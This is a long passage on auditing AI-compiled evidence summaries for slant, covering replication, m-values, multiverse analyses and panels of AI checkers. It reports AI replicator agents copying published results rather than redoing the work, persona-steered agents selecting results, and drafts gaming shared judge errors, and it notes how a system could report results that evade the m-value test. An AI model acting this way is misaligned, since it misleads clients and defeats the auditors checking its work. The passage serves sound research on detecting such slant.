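A fresh search is the only one of the four depths that can find the two paywalled studies missing from the wage subsidy pack. Checking the system's decisions about the studies it did find is easier, but can't reveal the missing ones. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that keep a meta-analysis of human–AI collaboration up to date. Its developers had a model from another company recheck random samples of 30 papers. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% after full-text review. The disagreements at the second stage arose because the checking model couldn't get the full text.

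The developers plan larger samples, which they will need because three disagreements out of 30 can't show a direction. Even with no slant, all three would fall on the same side a quarter of the time. The access problem also applies to audits, since an auditor blocked by the same paywalls as the system will miss the same evidence.

A fresh search can also help estimate how many studies both searches missed. Suppose a librarian who hasn't seen the pack finds nine studies: the two paywalled ones and seven of the system's eight. If the two searches are independent, the librarian probably found about 7/8 of all the studies, just as they found 7/8 of the system's. The total is then about 9/(7/8), or 10.3. That is roughly one more than the librarian found, and the system's eighth study accounts for it, so there is little sign that both searches missed any. If the searches rely on the same databases,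 they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

Comparing the pack with published reviews is a poor substitute for redoing the work. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of reviews of AI in education. All 39 had positive findings, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. AI may well help students, but the reviews would also agree if they all drew on the same one-sided literature.

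### The Dutch audit of a climate assessment

Long before AI compiled evidence summaries, a government agency checked a major one for slant. In January 2010, the media reported two errors in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The report had said that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 and that 55% of the Netherlands lay below sea level. The Dutch parliament demanded an investigation, and the environment minister assigned it to PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency.

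PBL couldn't redo an assessment that had taken hundreds of authors and reviewers five years. *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010) explains that PBL's analysts started with the 32 statements about regional impacts in the IPCC report's highest-level summary. They traced each one through the longer summaries and the chapters to the literature. They sorted the faults they found into two types of error and seven types of criticism, such as generalizing too far from a case study or giving an expert judgement without the reasoning.

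None of the 32 statements contained a significant error, but seven included information that the analysts couldn't adequately trace. The analysts found one new significant error in the chapters, which predicted a 50% to 60% fall in the productivity of anchovy fisheries off west Africa, but the source had predicted a fall of that size in extreme winds and turbulence.

The audit's most relevant finding for slant was that the summary's statements, as a group, singled out harmful effects of climate change, because the authors considered these the most relevant to policymakers. The governments that make up the IPCC had implicitly endorsed this approach, but the report didn't clearly explain it. PBL recommended that the next summary have one section on the full range of effects, including positive ones, and another on the most important negative effects.

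This is close to the problem with a slanted evidence pack, since the individual statements were largely sound but the selection favoured one side. Focusing on harm may be right for a document meant to warn of risks, as long as readers know its purpose. *Opening up scientific assessments for policy* (2013) later turned PBL's approach into a general method, and lists unexplained expert judgements among the most common weaknesses the audit found.

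For an AI evidence pack, the same approach would mean tracing every statement in the summary to its source, then listing the important findings in those sources that the summary left out. This takes far less work than repeating the search, but it can't reveal studies the system never found.

### When the replicator knows the answer

A replicator who can see the reported result may return it without redoing the work. Ten of the tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to say so. Claude Code and Codex both did this every time when they had only the replication materials. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code did so in 19 of 30 attempts (63.3%, with three runs of each task) and Codex in 90%. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, agents that could read the reported results tended to extract the expected number from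 the paper.

Copied answers are especially harmful in an audit for slant because they confirm whatever the pack reports. An auditor who looked only at the overall score would still conclude that seeing the paper helps, because it slightly improved both agents' accuracy over the full set of 221 tasks.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the published ones. With this prompt and the paper, Claude Code scored 70% on the impossible tasks and Codex scored 60%. With the paper but without this prompt, they had scored 63.3% and 90%. The prompt seems to have lowered Codex's score, while Claude Code's score had dropped because it saw the paper.

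In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, too, agents that could see the results often copied them, so the researchers blanked out the tables. They also searched the agents' logs for forbidden files and the agents' code for hard-coded results.

Replicators may follow a paper in subtler ways than copying its numbers. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 test claims from 180 published studies and got usable estimates for 169. The model reached the original conclusion in 80% of them, but its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24%. Part of the gap arose because some of the original data were unavailable, so the model had to use data from later replications.

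People had also reanalysed 82 of these studies. The model reached the original conclusion in 95% of them, and the people did in 83%. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but at only 0.11 with the human reanalysts'. Holtdirk and colleagues had told the model to calculate everything from the data, but they caution that its higher agreement may come from following the paper more closely rather than from greater accuracy.

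Hiding the methods section, or everything except the abstract, made little difference to how often the model recovered the original effect. The model may be able to work out a suitable method for itself, but abstracts usually state the main finding, so it may still have been working toward that finding. An auditor should give the replicator the question, the data and a blank table, and withhold the pack's results until the replicator has finished.

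### What deep audits cost

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study at ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for checks at the American Economic Association. Reanalysing a study as well as reproducing it takes much longer. The teams that did both for the 110 articles spent an average of 13 working days on each, with large differences between teams. In another project, 507 analysts took several years to reanalyse 100 studies.

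A client can therefore reserve deep audits for a random selection of packs. If 20 of a system's 100 packs are slanted, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only two are slanted, the chance is 19%. Random audits can catch a system that often slants its work, but they will probably miss one that does so only when the stakes are highest. The client should audit the most consequential packs every time and choose randomly among the others.

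AI makes redoing the work easier, but people still have to check what it finds. Liu and colleagues also had AI look for alternative analyses that would change a study's conclusions. Experts reviewed ten of the cases it flagged and rejected nine, and the tenth needed further review. Dong and colleagues mention an audit of papers from another machine learning conference in which the organizers had to withdraw a claim that one result was wrong. The replicator had compared running times in different units.

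### Replicators who lean

The people who redo the work may be slanted too. Suppose those who recoded the 400 consultation responses dislike the reform and read 5% of the favourable responses as unfavourable. The true share would then be about 58%, not 55%, and the 3.5-point margin of error doesn't include this error. Recoders with different views can help measure the problem, provided each codes the same responses without seeing the others' labels.

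Researchers who reanalyse published work may also prefer to overturn it, since a failed replication attracts more attention than a successful one. Brodeur and colleagues warn of "reverse specification searching", in which replicators selectively report insignificant results. They told their teams that the goal was to test the findings, not to disprove them, and only 3.6% of teams said they chose a paper because they doubted its main results. More experienced coders still found fewer results robust, probably because they were better at spotting weaknesses. Clients therefore affect the outcome through whom they hire as well as the instructions they give.

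PBL had a different conflict of interest, because it had contributed to earlier IPCC assessments and had supplied the incorrect text about Dutch land below sea level. To guard against prejudice, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised the audit. Some disputes remained. Pielke, a political scientist who studies disaster losses, called the audit a valuable effort but said it was in "obvious error" about hurricane losses in the United States (Pielke 2010).

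Even an impartial replication provides only one other answer. If a careful team leaves out the dropouts and weights the eight wage subsidy studies equally, it will get 4.6 points where the system got 3.6. Two results aren't enough to tell whether 3.6 is unusual or the answer most careful analysts would have reached.

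## The case for comparing a result with its alternatives

To judge whether 3.6 is unusual, an auditor needs to know what other reasonable analyses of the same eight studies would give. On this view, slant comes from which of the many valid analyses the system reported.

Methodologists call the freedom to choose among reasonable analyses *researcher degrees of freedom*. Some analysts exploit it deliberately, as in p-hacking. Others make a sensible choice after looking at the data, without realizing that different data would have led them to choose differently.

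### Many analysts, one dataset

The clearest evidence that these choices matter comes from *many-analyst studies*, in which independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. In one well-known study, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026).

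Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the teams' estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. The organizers recorded 107 common features of the analyses and the teams, but these explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. The teams had little reason to look for a striking result, since the organizers had promised everyone coauthorship regardless of their findings.

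Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses, because the data covered six areas of policy and more than one measure of immigration. Immigration might affect support for public pensions differently from support for public housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to see how much results vary when researchers receive a hypothesis and suitable data, as researchers often do, and not to find the best test of the hypothesis. That is a fair defence of the study, but an auditor still has to take Engzell's point seriously, since a result isn't slanted merely because it answers a slightly different question from the others.

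### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou repeated the immigration exercise with AI agents for *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They also asked whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each of the four questions, they gave 20 agents a persona from one side of the debate and 20 a persona from the other, for a total of 160 agents. They ended every persona with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and did not ask any agent for a particular result.

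Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, reviewing its earlier results before each new round, and then chose one of the 100 to report. Agents with the anti-immigration persona tended to report that immigration reduces support for welfare, and those with the pro-immigration persona tended to report the opposite. The average gap between the two groups' estimates was 0.020, or 2 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Among 42 human teams with a stated view, the gap was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large.

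The human figure is disputed. Breznau and colleagues originally found no association between researchers' beliefs and their results. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) later reported one from the same project. But *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) found that a coding error had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted that association. With the error corrected, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. The 72% is therefore an uncertain benchmark, though the gap between the agents doesn't depend on it.

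Miao and colleagues also tested whether the agents would still disagree without a real effect. They shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, so that any remaining link with welfare attitudes was accidental. The two sides still differed by 0.008, 40% of the gap in the real data. The real data probably gave the agents more to choose from, because different measures of immigration relate to welfare attitudes in different ways.

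Reviewers found little wrong with these reports. An AI reviewer built on another company's model passed 137 of the 160 (86%), at similar rates for both sides, and the gaps above come only from reports that passed. Three human experts each judged the same 40 reports, and the majority found no major error in 31. The AI agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40, about the number expected by chance if it also passed 86% of these reports. Miao and colleagues call the agreement moderate, based on a measure designed for cases where most verdicts are the same.

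### Exploring and selecting

The agents' logs show that agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them widened over the next nine rounds as they tried different kinds of model, and widened again when each agent chose which model to report. Both steps contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

In one case, two agents ran nearly the same simple regression and got similar negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took its estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed its estimate to other differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. The adjustment is standard, and a reviewer would probably welcome it, but it introduces slant when an agent makes it only after an unwelcome result.

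A client can limit biased selection by setting a rule in advance for choosing among the fitted models. This does less to limit biased exploration, because the list of models to choose from would still be one-sided.

The persona prompts were stronger than a passing remark from a client. The pro-immigration persona described a scientist who approaches analysis from that perspective, and the instructions told every agent to recall its perspective at the start of each round. A milder prompt may have much less effect. Alizadeh and colleagues, who used the same immigration data, found that stating a belief hardly changed the average estimate.

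Bertran and colleagues compared mild and strong prompts. They collected 4,946 analyses from four models, using the referee data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a US survey covering television news and political views. Every agent had to estimate the same prespecified quantity, which removes much of Engzell's objection. One persona described the hypothesis as implausible, and another encouraged the agent to search for specifications that supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two personas by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The difference was modest between personas that only described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible.

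An AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and passed 3,303 of them. It rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement, compared with 23% of those with a neutral prompt. These rejections narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it. Access to the transcripts probably helped the auditor a lot in catching the more blatant cases. The reviewers in Miao and colleagues' experiment, who saw only a summary of each final analysis, passed both sides at similar rates.

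### The m-value

A p-value holds the analysis fixed and measures how unusual the result would be across repeated samples of data. Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, which holds the data fixed and measures how unusual the result is across defensible analyses:

*m* = 2 × min{P(*T* ≤ *t*₀), P(*T* ≥ *t*₀)}

Here *t*₀ is the reported result and *T* is the result of a specification drawn at random from a reference set of defensible ones. The auditor finds the share of specifications with results at or below *t*₀ and the share with results at or above it, then doubles the smaller share, as in the sign test. An auditor who named the suspected direction beforehand can use the share on that side without doubling it.

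Suppose there are ten defensible ways to weight or restrict the eight wage subsidy studies and two ways to treat the dropouts. That makes 20 specifications:

| Treatment of dropouts | Estimated effects (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Left out | 3.8, 4.0, 4.2, 4.3, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 |
| Counted as out of work | 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 3.9, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.5, 4.7, 4.9 |

The system reported 3.6. Only 2 of the 20 estimates are that low, a share of 0.10, so *m* = 0.20. An analyst who picked a specification at random would get a result at least this extreme, in either direction, about one time in five, so the result is hardly proof of slant. The list may be more useful to the minister, because 15 of the 20 estimates reach the break-even line of 4 points, and a briefing that argues for stopping the subsidy relies on the other five.

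Twenty specifications are too few for a strict test. Even the lowest result among them, 3.4, has an m-value of 0.10, so with a threshold of 0.05 the auditor could never flag a result from within the set. Flagging one requires more than 40 specifications.

A larger set doesn't guarantee much power either. If a system tries ten specifications at random and reports the least favourable result, that result's m-value will be below 0.05 only 22% of the time (1 − 0.975¹⁰). If it tries 100, this happens 92% of the time. A system built to avoid detection could report a result near the tenth percentile every time, which gives an m-value of about 0.20 and passes the test.

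But it would always fall on the same side. The auditor can record whether each pack's result is above or below the middle of its own reference set, then apply the sign test described earlier. Ten results out of ten would fall on one side by chance in about one audit in 500, provided the packs don't all depend on the same few rules.

### Agentic Bootstrap

People rarely record every analysis they consider, and listing the alternatives by hand is laborious. Miao and colleagues therefore use AI agents to build the reference set, a method they call *Agentic Bootstrap*:

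1. A language model writes three personas for the question, one for each side and one neutral.
2. Twenty agents with each persona analyse the data and fit 100 specifications each. Their instructions tell them to vary seven kinds of choice, including the outcome, the sample and the controls.
3. The agents log every specification they fit, including those they would never report.
4. One AI reviews and repairs each specification, and another discards those with major errors.
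5. The auditor finds where the reported result falls among the remaining ones and calculates its m-value.

For the immigration question, this produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed the review. It cost about $100. The middle 95% of the results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect (*z* = −5.3) to a significant positive one (*z* = 2.9). Measured in effect size, that range was 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis. The confidence interval in an evidence pack can therefore leave out most of the uncertainty.

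The 4,392 specifications came from only 60 agents, and specifications from the same agent tend to resemble one another. Miao and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole runs when they calculate the uncertainty. If any two specifications from the same run had a correlation of 0.1, the full set would be equivalent to about 530 independent specifications by the earlier formula for effective sample size, which is still plenty for most purposes.

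Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications reported by the human teams. About 5% of random draws from the reference set would fall below 0.05, but 13.5% of the human results did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

The human teams may simply have used a wider range of analyses than the agents. About a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never produced. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, also found a narrower range among AI analysts when they gave 150 agents a finance task modelled on a many-analyst study. An honest analysis will get a small m-value if its result falls outside the agents' range. The human teams also submitted their analysis plans before running their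 models, which should have left less room for selecting results. The 13.5% is therefore better evidence that the agents' reference set is too narrow than that the researchers picked their results, although both could be true.

### Listing the choices in advance

An auditor can list the analytical choices and run every combination, rather than sample whatever analyses agents try. Researchers call this a *multiverse analysis*. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had AI agents do this for 324 papers about 13 natural experiments. Natural experiments are events, such as a new trading rule for only some shares, that let researchers compare those affected with those that were not.

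One agent listed the choices behind each paper's main estimate, typically 26 choices with a total of 215 options. A second agent rated each option valid, questionable or invalid. It then selected the four to eight choices it considered most consequential, discarded their invalid options and combined the rest into a grid of specifications. It fixed the grid and the method for calculating statistical significance before any agent had estimated an alternative, so it could not choose options based on their results. The typical grid had 192 specifications, and the whole study had 62,409.

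For claims that an event had an effect in a particular direction, an average of 68% of specifications kept the published sign, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. For 23% of the claims, no specification met both conditions.

Much of the apparent fragility in these figures may come from rebuilding the data. Gao and Xiao could find the original data or code for just 20 papers, and the agents usually had to rebuild the data from newer versions of the databases. The agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. Among claims whose main estimate they reproduced, an average of 41% of specifications supported the claim, compared with 14% for the rest.

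Gao and Xiao also examined how support for a claim changes as the analysis moves away from the published one. Among reproduced claims, the published specification supported the claim in 81% of cases. Support fell to 64% of specifications with one choice changed and 47% with three or more changed. Selective reporting would produce such a decline, but so would the way they selected claims. A claim counted as reproduced only if the published specification had given a p-value of 0.10 or less, which favored that specification over the alternatives.

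A result can be sound without holding under every alternative, because some alternatives add noise and others change what the estimate measures. Gao and Xiao warn that if readers expect every check to succeed, authors may report only those that do. An AI system that compiles evidence could learn to do the same from a client who rejects any summary containing a failed check.

For a client, such a grid may be most useful for identifying the choice that matters. In 16% of the finance papers, a single choice decided the result, meaning that the claim held in at least half of the specifications under one option and in at most a tenth under another. Specialists can sensibly discuss whether a particular way of measuring the outcome suits the question much more easily than whether 25% support is enough. The papers did not mention 42% of the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the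 claims, so readers often had no chance to discuss either question.

### Who chooses the alternatives

The m-value is only as neutral as the reference set. If the agents that build the set share a report's slant, the report looks more typical. For example, if every agent counts dropouts as out of work, as the compiling system did, only the lower row of the wage subsidy table remains, and the m-value for the result of 3.6 rises from 0.20 to 0.40.

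Someone can also easily stretch the reference set on purpose. Adding five weakly justified analyses with results below 3.6 to the original 20 raises the m-value to 0.56. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that poorly justified alternatives can hide real effects, and that AI-built multiverses could make it easier for researchers to pick the results they want. A compiling system should therefore never supply the reference set for its own work.

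Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, make a related criticism of the choice of personas. Adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could pull the set towards negative estimates, so the same report on the same data might no longer look extreme. They also find that the latest models seem to resist steering by personas. If so, Agentic Bootstrap may produce less varied sets with newer models than with the one Miao and colleagues used.

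The mix of models in the reference set matters too. Gao and Xiao asked 150 agents, among other things, how trading volume had changed over time. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation between their answers. If most agents in a reference set prefer dollars, a sound report that measures volume in shares will look like an outlier. Different model families had stable preferences of this kind, so replacing the model could move the centre of the set.

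Getting the agents to review one another's work would not solve this, because AI peer review left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread shrank sharply, but largely because they imitated those reports. Agents that build a reference set should therefore not see one another's work, since copying would narrow the set and make any independent analysis look suspicious.

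A reference set can also miss a choice. Miao and colleagues' instructions named seven kinds of choice in advance. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues gave their agents more freedom, and about a third of 1,120 items recovered from the analyses did not fit the researchers' prepared list of choices. One decision missing from the list changed the conclusion.

In the wage subsidy example, all 20 specifications start from the same eight studies, so they leave out the choice of which studies to include. Miao and colleagues suggest that agents could also vary the data, but their experiments kept it fixed.

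### When the unusual analysis is better

A small m-value shows that a result is unusual, but the unusual analysis may be the best one. For example, economists often study laws that states adopt in different years. A common method, two-way fixed effects regression, can use states that have already adopted the law as a comparison group for states that adopt it later, which can distort the estimate. Newer methods avoid this problem. An analyst who switched to one of them early might have got an unusual result because other analysts were still using the flawed method.

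Gao and Xiao deal with this by rating the options before they see any estimates. Under their rules, the auditing agent can exclude the older method in such cases, even if the original paper used it. This protects a good minority method only if whoever writes the rules already knows it is better. The auditing agent also rated 27% of all options questionable, and these count as much as valid options in the final percentage.

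Some evidence suggests that extreme results deserve suspicion. An earlier version of Borjas and Breznau's *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* reported that teams with strong views on immigration used methods that other participants rated lower. These lower-rated methods helped produce the differences in results between teams at the two extremes of opinion. However, peers may also give low ratings to methods they don't know well.

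Miao and colleagues describe the m-value as a diagnostic that has meaning only relative to a declared reference set, and ask users to report how they built the set. A low value is a reason to ask why the system chose that analysis. A good answer would be a methodological reason that the system recorded before it saw the result. If the working record shows that the reason appeared only after 40 other models had failed to produce the desired answer, the auditor should find it much less convincing.

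### Rerunning the same system on other samples

Gunsilius and colleagues point out that a small m-value also doesn't establish whether the reported result is strong evidence for an effect. They propose a different comparison, in which the auditor keeps the system and its prompt fixed and changes the data. This requires no personas or list of alternatives.

The auditor first runs the reported analysis on many random subsamples of the data and sorts them by whether the p-value is at least as small as the reported one. The system then starts afresh on subsamples from both groups, and the auditor records how often it chooses the same analysis again. The corrected p-value is

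*p*(corrected) = *p*(reported) × *λ*

where *λ* is the probability that the system chooses the analysis when it gives such a small p-value, divided by the probability that it chooses the analysis at all. If a system reports *p* = 0.03 and *λ* is 2, the corrected p-value is 0.06.

When asked for a compelling finding, four agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time on simulated data with no real effects. A correction brought this false-positive rate close to the intended 5%. It works only if the auditor can divide the data into independent units and the system chooses in much the same way on smaller samples. It also requires many reruns of the system, so an auditor who has only the evidence pack can't use it.

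This method and the m-value catch different kinds of slant. A system that always counts dropouts as out of work will make the same choice on every subsample, so *λ* will be 1 and the correction will change nothing. The m-value can reveal this slant if the agents that produced the reference set don't share it. If a system and those agents all pick analyses that give small p-values, the system's report may look typical, but the reruns can still show that its choice depends on the result.

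### Two reference sets compared

Miao and colleagues' best answer to the worry about the agents is a second reference set, built with OpenAI's Codex instead of Claude Code. The two sets gave nearly the same ranking of the human results, with a correlation of 0.93, and the same answer in 93% of cases on whether a result's m-value was below 0.05.

Most results had m-values well above 0.05, which makes the 93% agreement look better than it is. The first set flagged about 121 of the 897 results. If the second set flagged the same number, 93% agreement would mean that the two sets had about 90 flags in common, so roughly one flag in four would disappear when the auditor switched systems. The ranking seems fairly dependable, but a client should not attach serious consequences to whether a pack falls just above or just below 0.05.

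The sets could also agree with each other and both be centred on the wrong value. If both systems had learned to count dropouts as out of work, they would agree with each other and with the slanted pack. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that AI analysts may share blind spots from their training data.

An auditor could look for such habits with artificial data in which the true effect is known. Suppose eight simulated studies have a true effect of 5 points and lose a tenth of their participants at random. Agents that leave out the dropouts will get about 5.0 on average, and agents that count them as out of work will get about 4.5. If the whole reference set centres on 4.5, the auditor has found a shared habit that no comparison between the two systems would have revealed. But this result depends on people dropping out at random. If people who lose their jobs are harder to trace, leaving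 them out could be the greater mistake.

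## The case for having several AI systems check the work

Testing for shared habits one at a time is slow, and few clients can pay people to redo every pack. It is cheaper to give the pack to several AI systems from different companies. Each one checks whether the cited studies support each statement, or estimates the same figure from the same sources, and the auditor takes the majority verdict or the average. Any one system's quirks should then have little effect on the result, and a compiling system that has learned to satisfy one checker would have to satisfy most of them.

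### The jury theorem

The mathematical argument comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose that each member of a jury is right with probability *p*, that *p* is above one half, and that the members make their mistakes independently. If the number of members *k* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of

C(*k*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

for *i* from (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*. This approaches certainty as the jury grows.

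If an AI checker is right 70% of the time about whether a source supports a statement, a majority vote will be right 78% of the time with three such checkers, 90% with nine, and 98% with 25. Nine checkers voting together would make about a third as many mistakes as one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites some practical support from Verga and colleagues, whose panels of smaller models outperformed single large ones across six datasets.

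The theorem also works in reverse. If each checker is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and adding more checkers makes it worse. This can happen on some items even if the checkers are good on average. Suppose each checker is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where a shared habit misleads them. Their average accuracy is 70%, and if it were 70% on every item, a majority of nine would be right 90% of the time. Instead it is right about 80% of the time, and adding more checkers doesn't help, because the majority is nearly always wrong on the misleading items.

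Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. In the example, the checkers may well be independent on any single item, but then nobody can assume that each is more likely to be right than wrong on it. Across all the items they are competent, but they tend to fail on the same ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* therefore calls Condorcet's conclusions about the wisdom of crowds controversial, though they have shaped the field.

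### What averaging removes

Slant is a habit of this kind. Suppose several systems estimate the same quantity and each one reports

estimate = truth + *b* + noise

where *b* is a slant common to all of them and the noise is each system's own, with an average of zero and a variance of *s*². Averaging *k* estimates leaves *b* as it was and divides the variance of the noise by *k*. The mean squared error of the average is therefore

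*b*² + *s*²/*k*

and no number of systems can bring it below *b*².

In the simulated wage subsidy studies, the true effect was 5.0 points, and agents that counted dropouts as out of work got about 4.5. So *b* is −0.5. If *s* is 0.6 and the average comes out at exactly 4.5, the result looks like this:

| Systems | Mean squared error | 95% interval around the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 3.3 to 5.7 |
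| 9 | 0.29 | 4.1 to 4.9 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 4.4 to 4.6 |

Using nine systems instead of one improves the estimate, cutting the mean squared error by more than half. But the narrower interval no longer includes the true value, as the interval for one system did, so the client gets a more precise answer that is wrong.

Disagreement between the systems does not reveal a slant they all share. If we subtract the average estimate from any one system's estimate, the truth and the shared slant *b* both cancel, leaving only that system's noise minus the average noise. Nine systems with a shared slant of −0.5 will therefore disagree exactly as much as the same nine would with no slant.

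Real systems also have lasting individual biases, which averaging does reduce. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models evaluators whose biases are partly shared and partly individual. When their biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging twelve evaluators reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones would, but it cuts noise to 0.29 of a single evaluator's. Arbuzov also describes a type of bias that an auditor can cancel by design. If an AI judge favours whichever text comes first, showing it both orders and averaging the scores removes the preference. This does not remove a preference for longer texts, because changing the order does not change their length.

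### Why the scores can't reveal a shared slant

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the scores can find an error common to all the judges without further information or assumptions. If we add some amount to each item's supposed true quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's supposed error on that item, every score stays the same, so the scores fit both accounts equally well.

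For example, suppose five systems rate the strength of the evidence for the subsidy out of ten and give it 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. A reader can't tell from these scores alone whether the evidence deserves a 7 and the errors cancel out, or it deserves a 5 and every system scored it about two points too high.

The problem gets worse if the compiling system can try many drafts. Afrin and Shihab analyse a generator that produces *K* candidates and submits the one its judges score highest. If the judges overrate every draft by the same amount, the same draft still wins, but a shared error that varies between drafts can change the winner. If all the judges mistake cautious wording for accuracy, for example, the winning draft will tend to be cautious. Leaving aside any constant overrating, the upper limit on how much the winner's score overstates its quality grows with √(2 ln *K*). For normally distributed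 errors, that limit is about 2.1 standard deviations of the panel's average error with ten drafts and 3.0 with a hundred. A client who uses a panel for the final audit should therefore prevent the compiling system from using the same panel's scores to revise its drafts.

The solution is an *anchor*, a measure of quality that comes from outside the panel, such as the 400 consultation responses that people coded by hand. But if a human coder misreads a response that all the systems read correctly, the systems will seem to have made the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error the panel shares, and that using two anchors with independent errors solves this. The anchors work best when they are produced in different ways, such as by an exact calculation and by a separate judge.

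### How many votes a panel is worth

Measurements show that real systems' errors overlap discouragingly often. A *shared error* is a mistake that two or more checkers make on the same item. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent opinions a panel is equivalent to once we allow for shared errors. We calculate it with the formula for the effective sample size of related choices, replacing the choices with checkers.

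Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. This is close to checking whether a source supports a statement. A hundred people had judged each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

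The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single model nearly matched the panel at 71.8%, and on two further datasets the best model beat the panel (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). A client can't simply use the best model instead, because identifying it requires items with known answers.

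When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but they would almost always have been right if their errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Their wrong answers on those items also leaned towards "contradiction", which made up about half of them but was the right answer for only 16.5% of the full set. If most of the statements in an evidence pack favoured a subsidy, checkers with this bias would make the case for it look weaker than it was.

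Better ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their error patterns statistically, but the dependable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independence. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the crowd, since people were divided on many of the items. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people were worth between 4 and 6 votes.

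Stronger models don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with a reference answer. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had an average error correlation of 0.56 and made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their three votes were worth only 1.41 independent votes.

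The majority of these three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download), which were worth 2.77 votes. An auditor who chose a panel by its effective number of votes would have picked the much worse one. That number can also rise as a panel's verdicts become less reliable. When Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers to imitate a group of judges failing together, the correlation between votes fell and the panel's effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

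Counting every vote as a separate observation can mislead an auditor too. In the same project, a test that pooled ten judges' votes found a significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that counted each item once did not. If an auditor asks ten systems which way 60 judgement calls lean, the 600 votes count as at most 60 separate observations.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

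In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a task rating job applicants. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Some of this excess would occur even if the models made their errors independently, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

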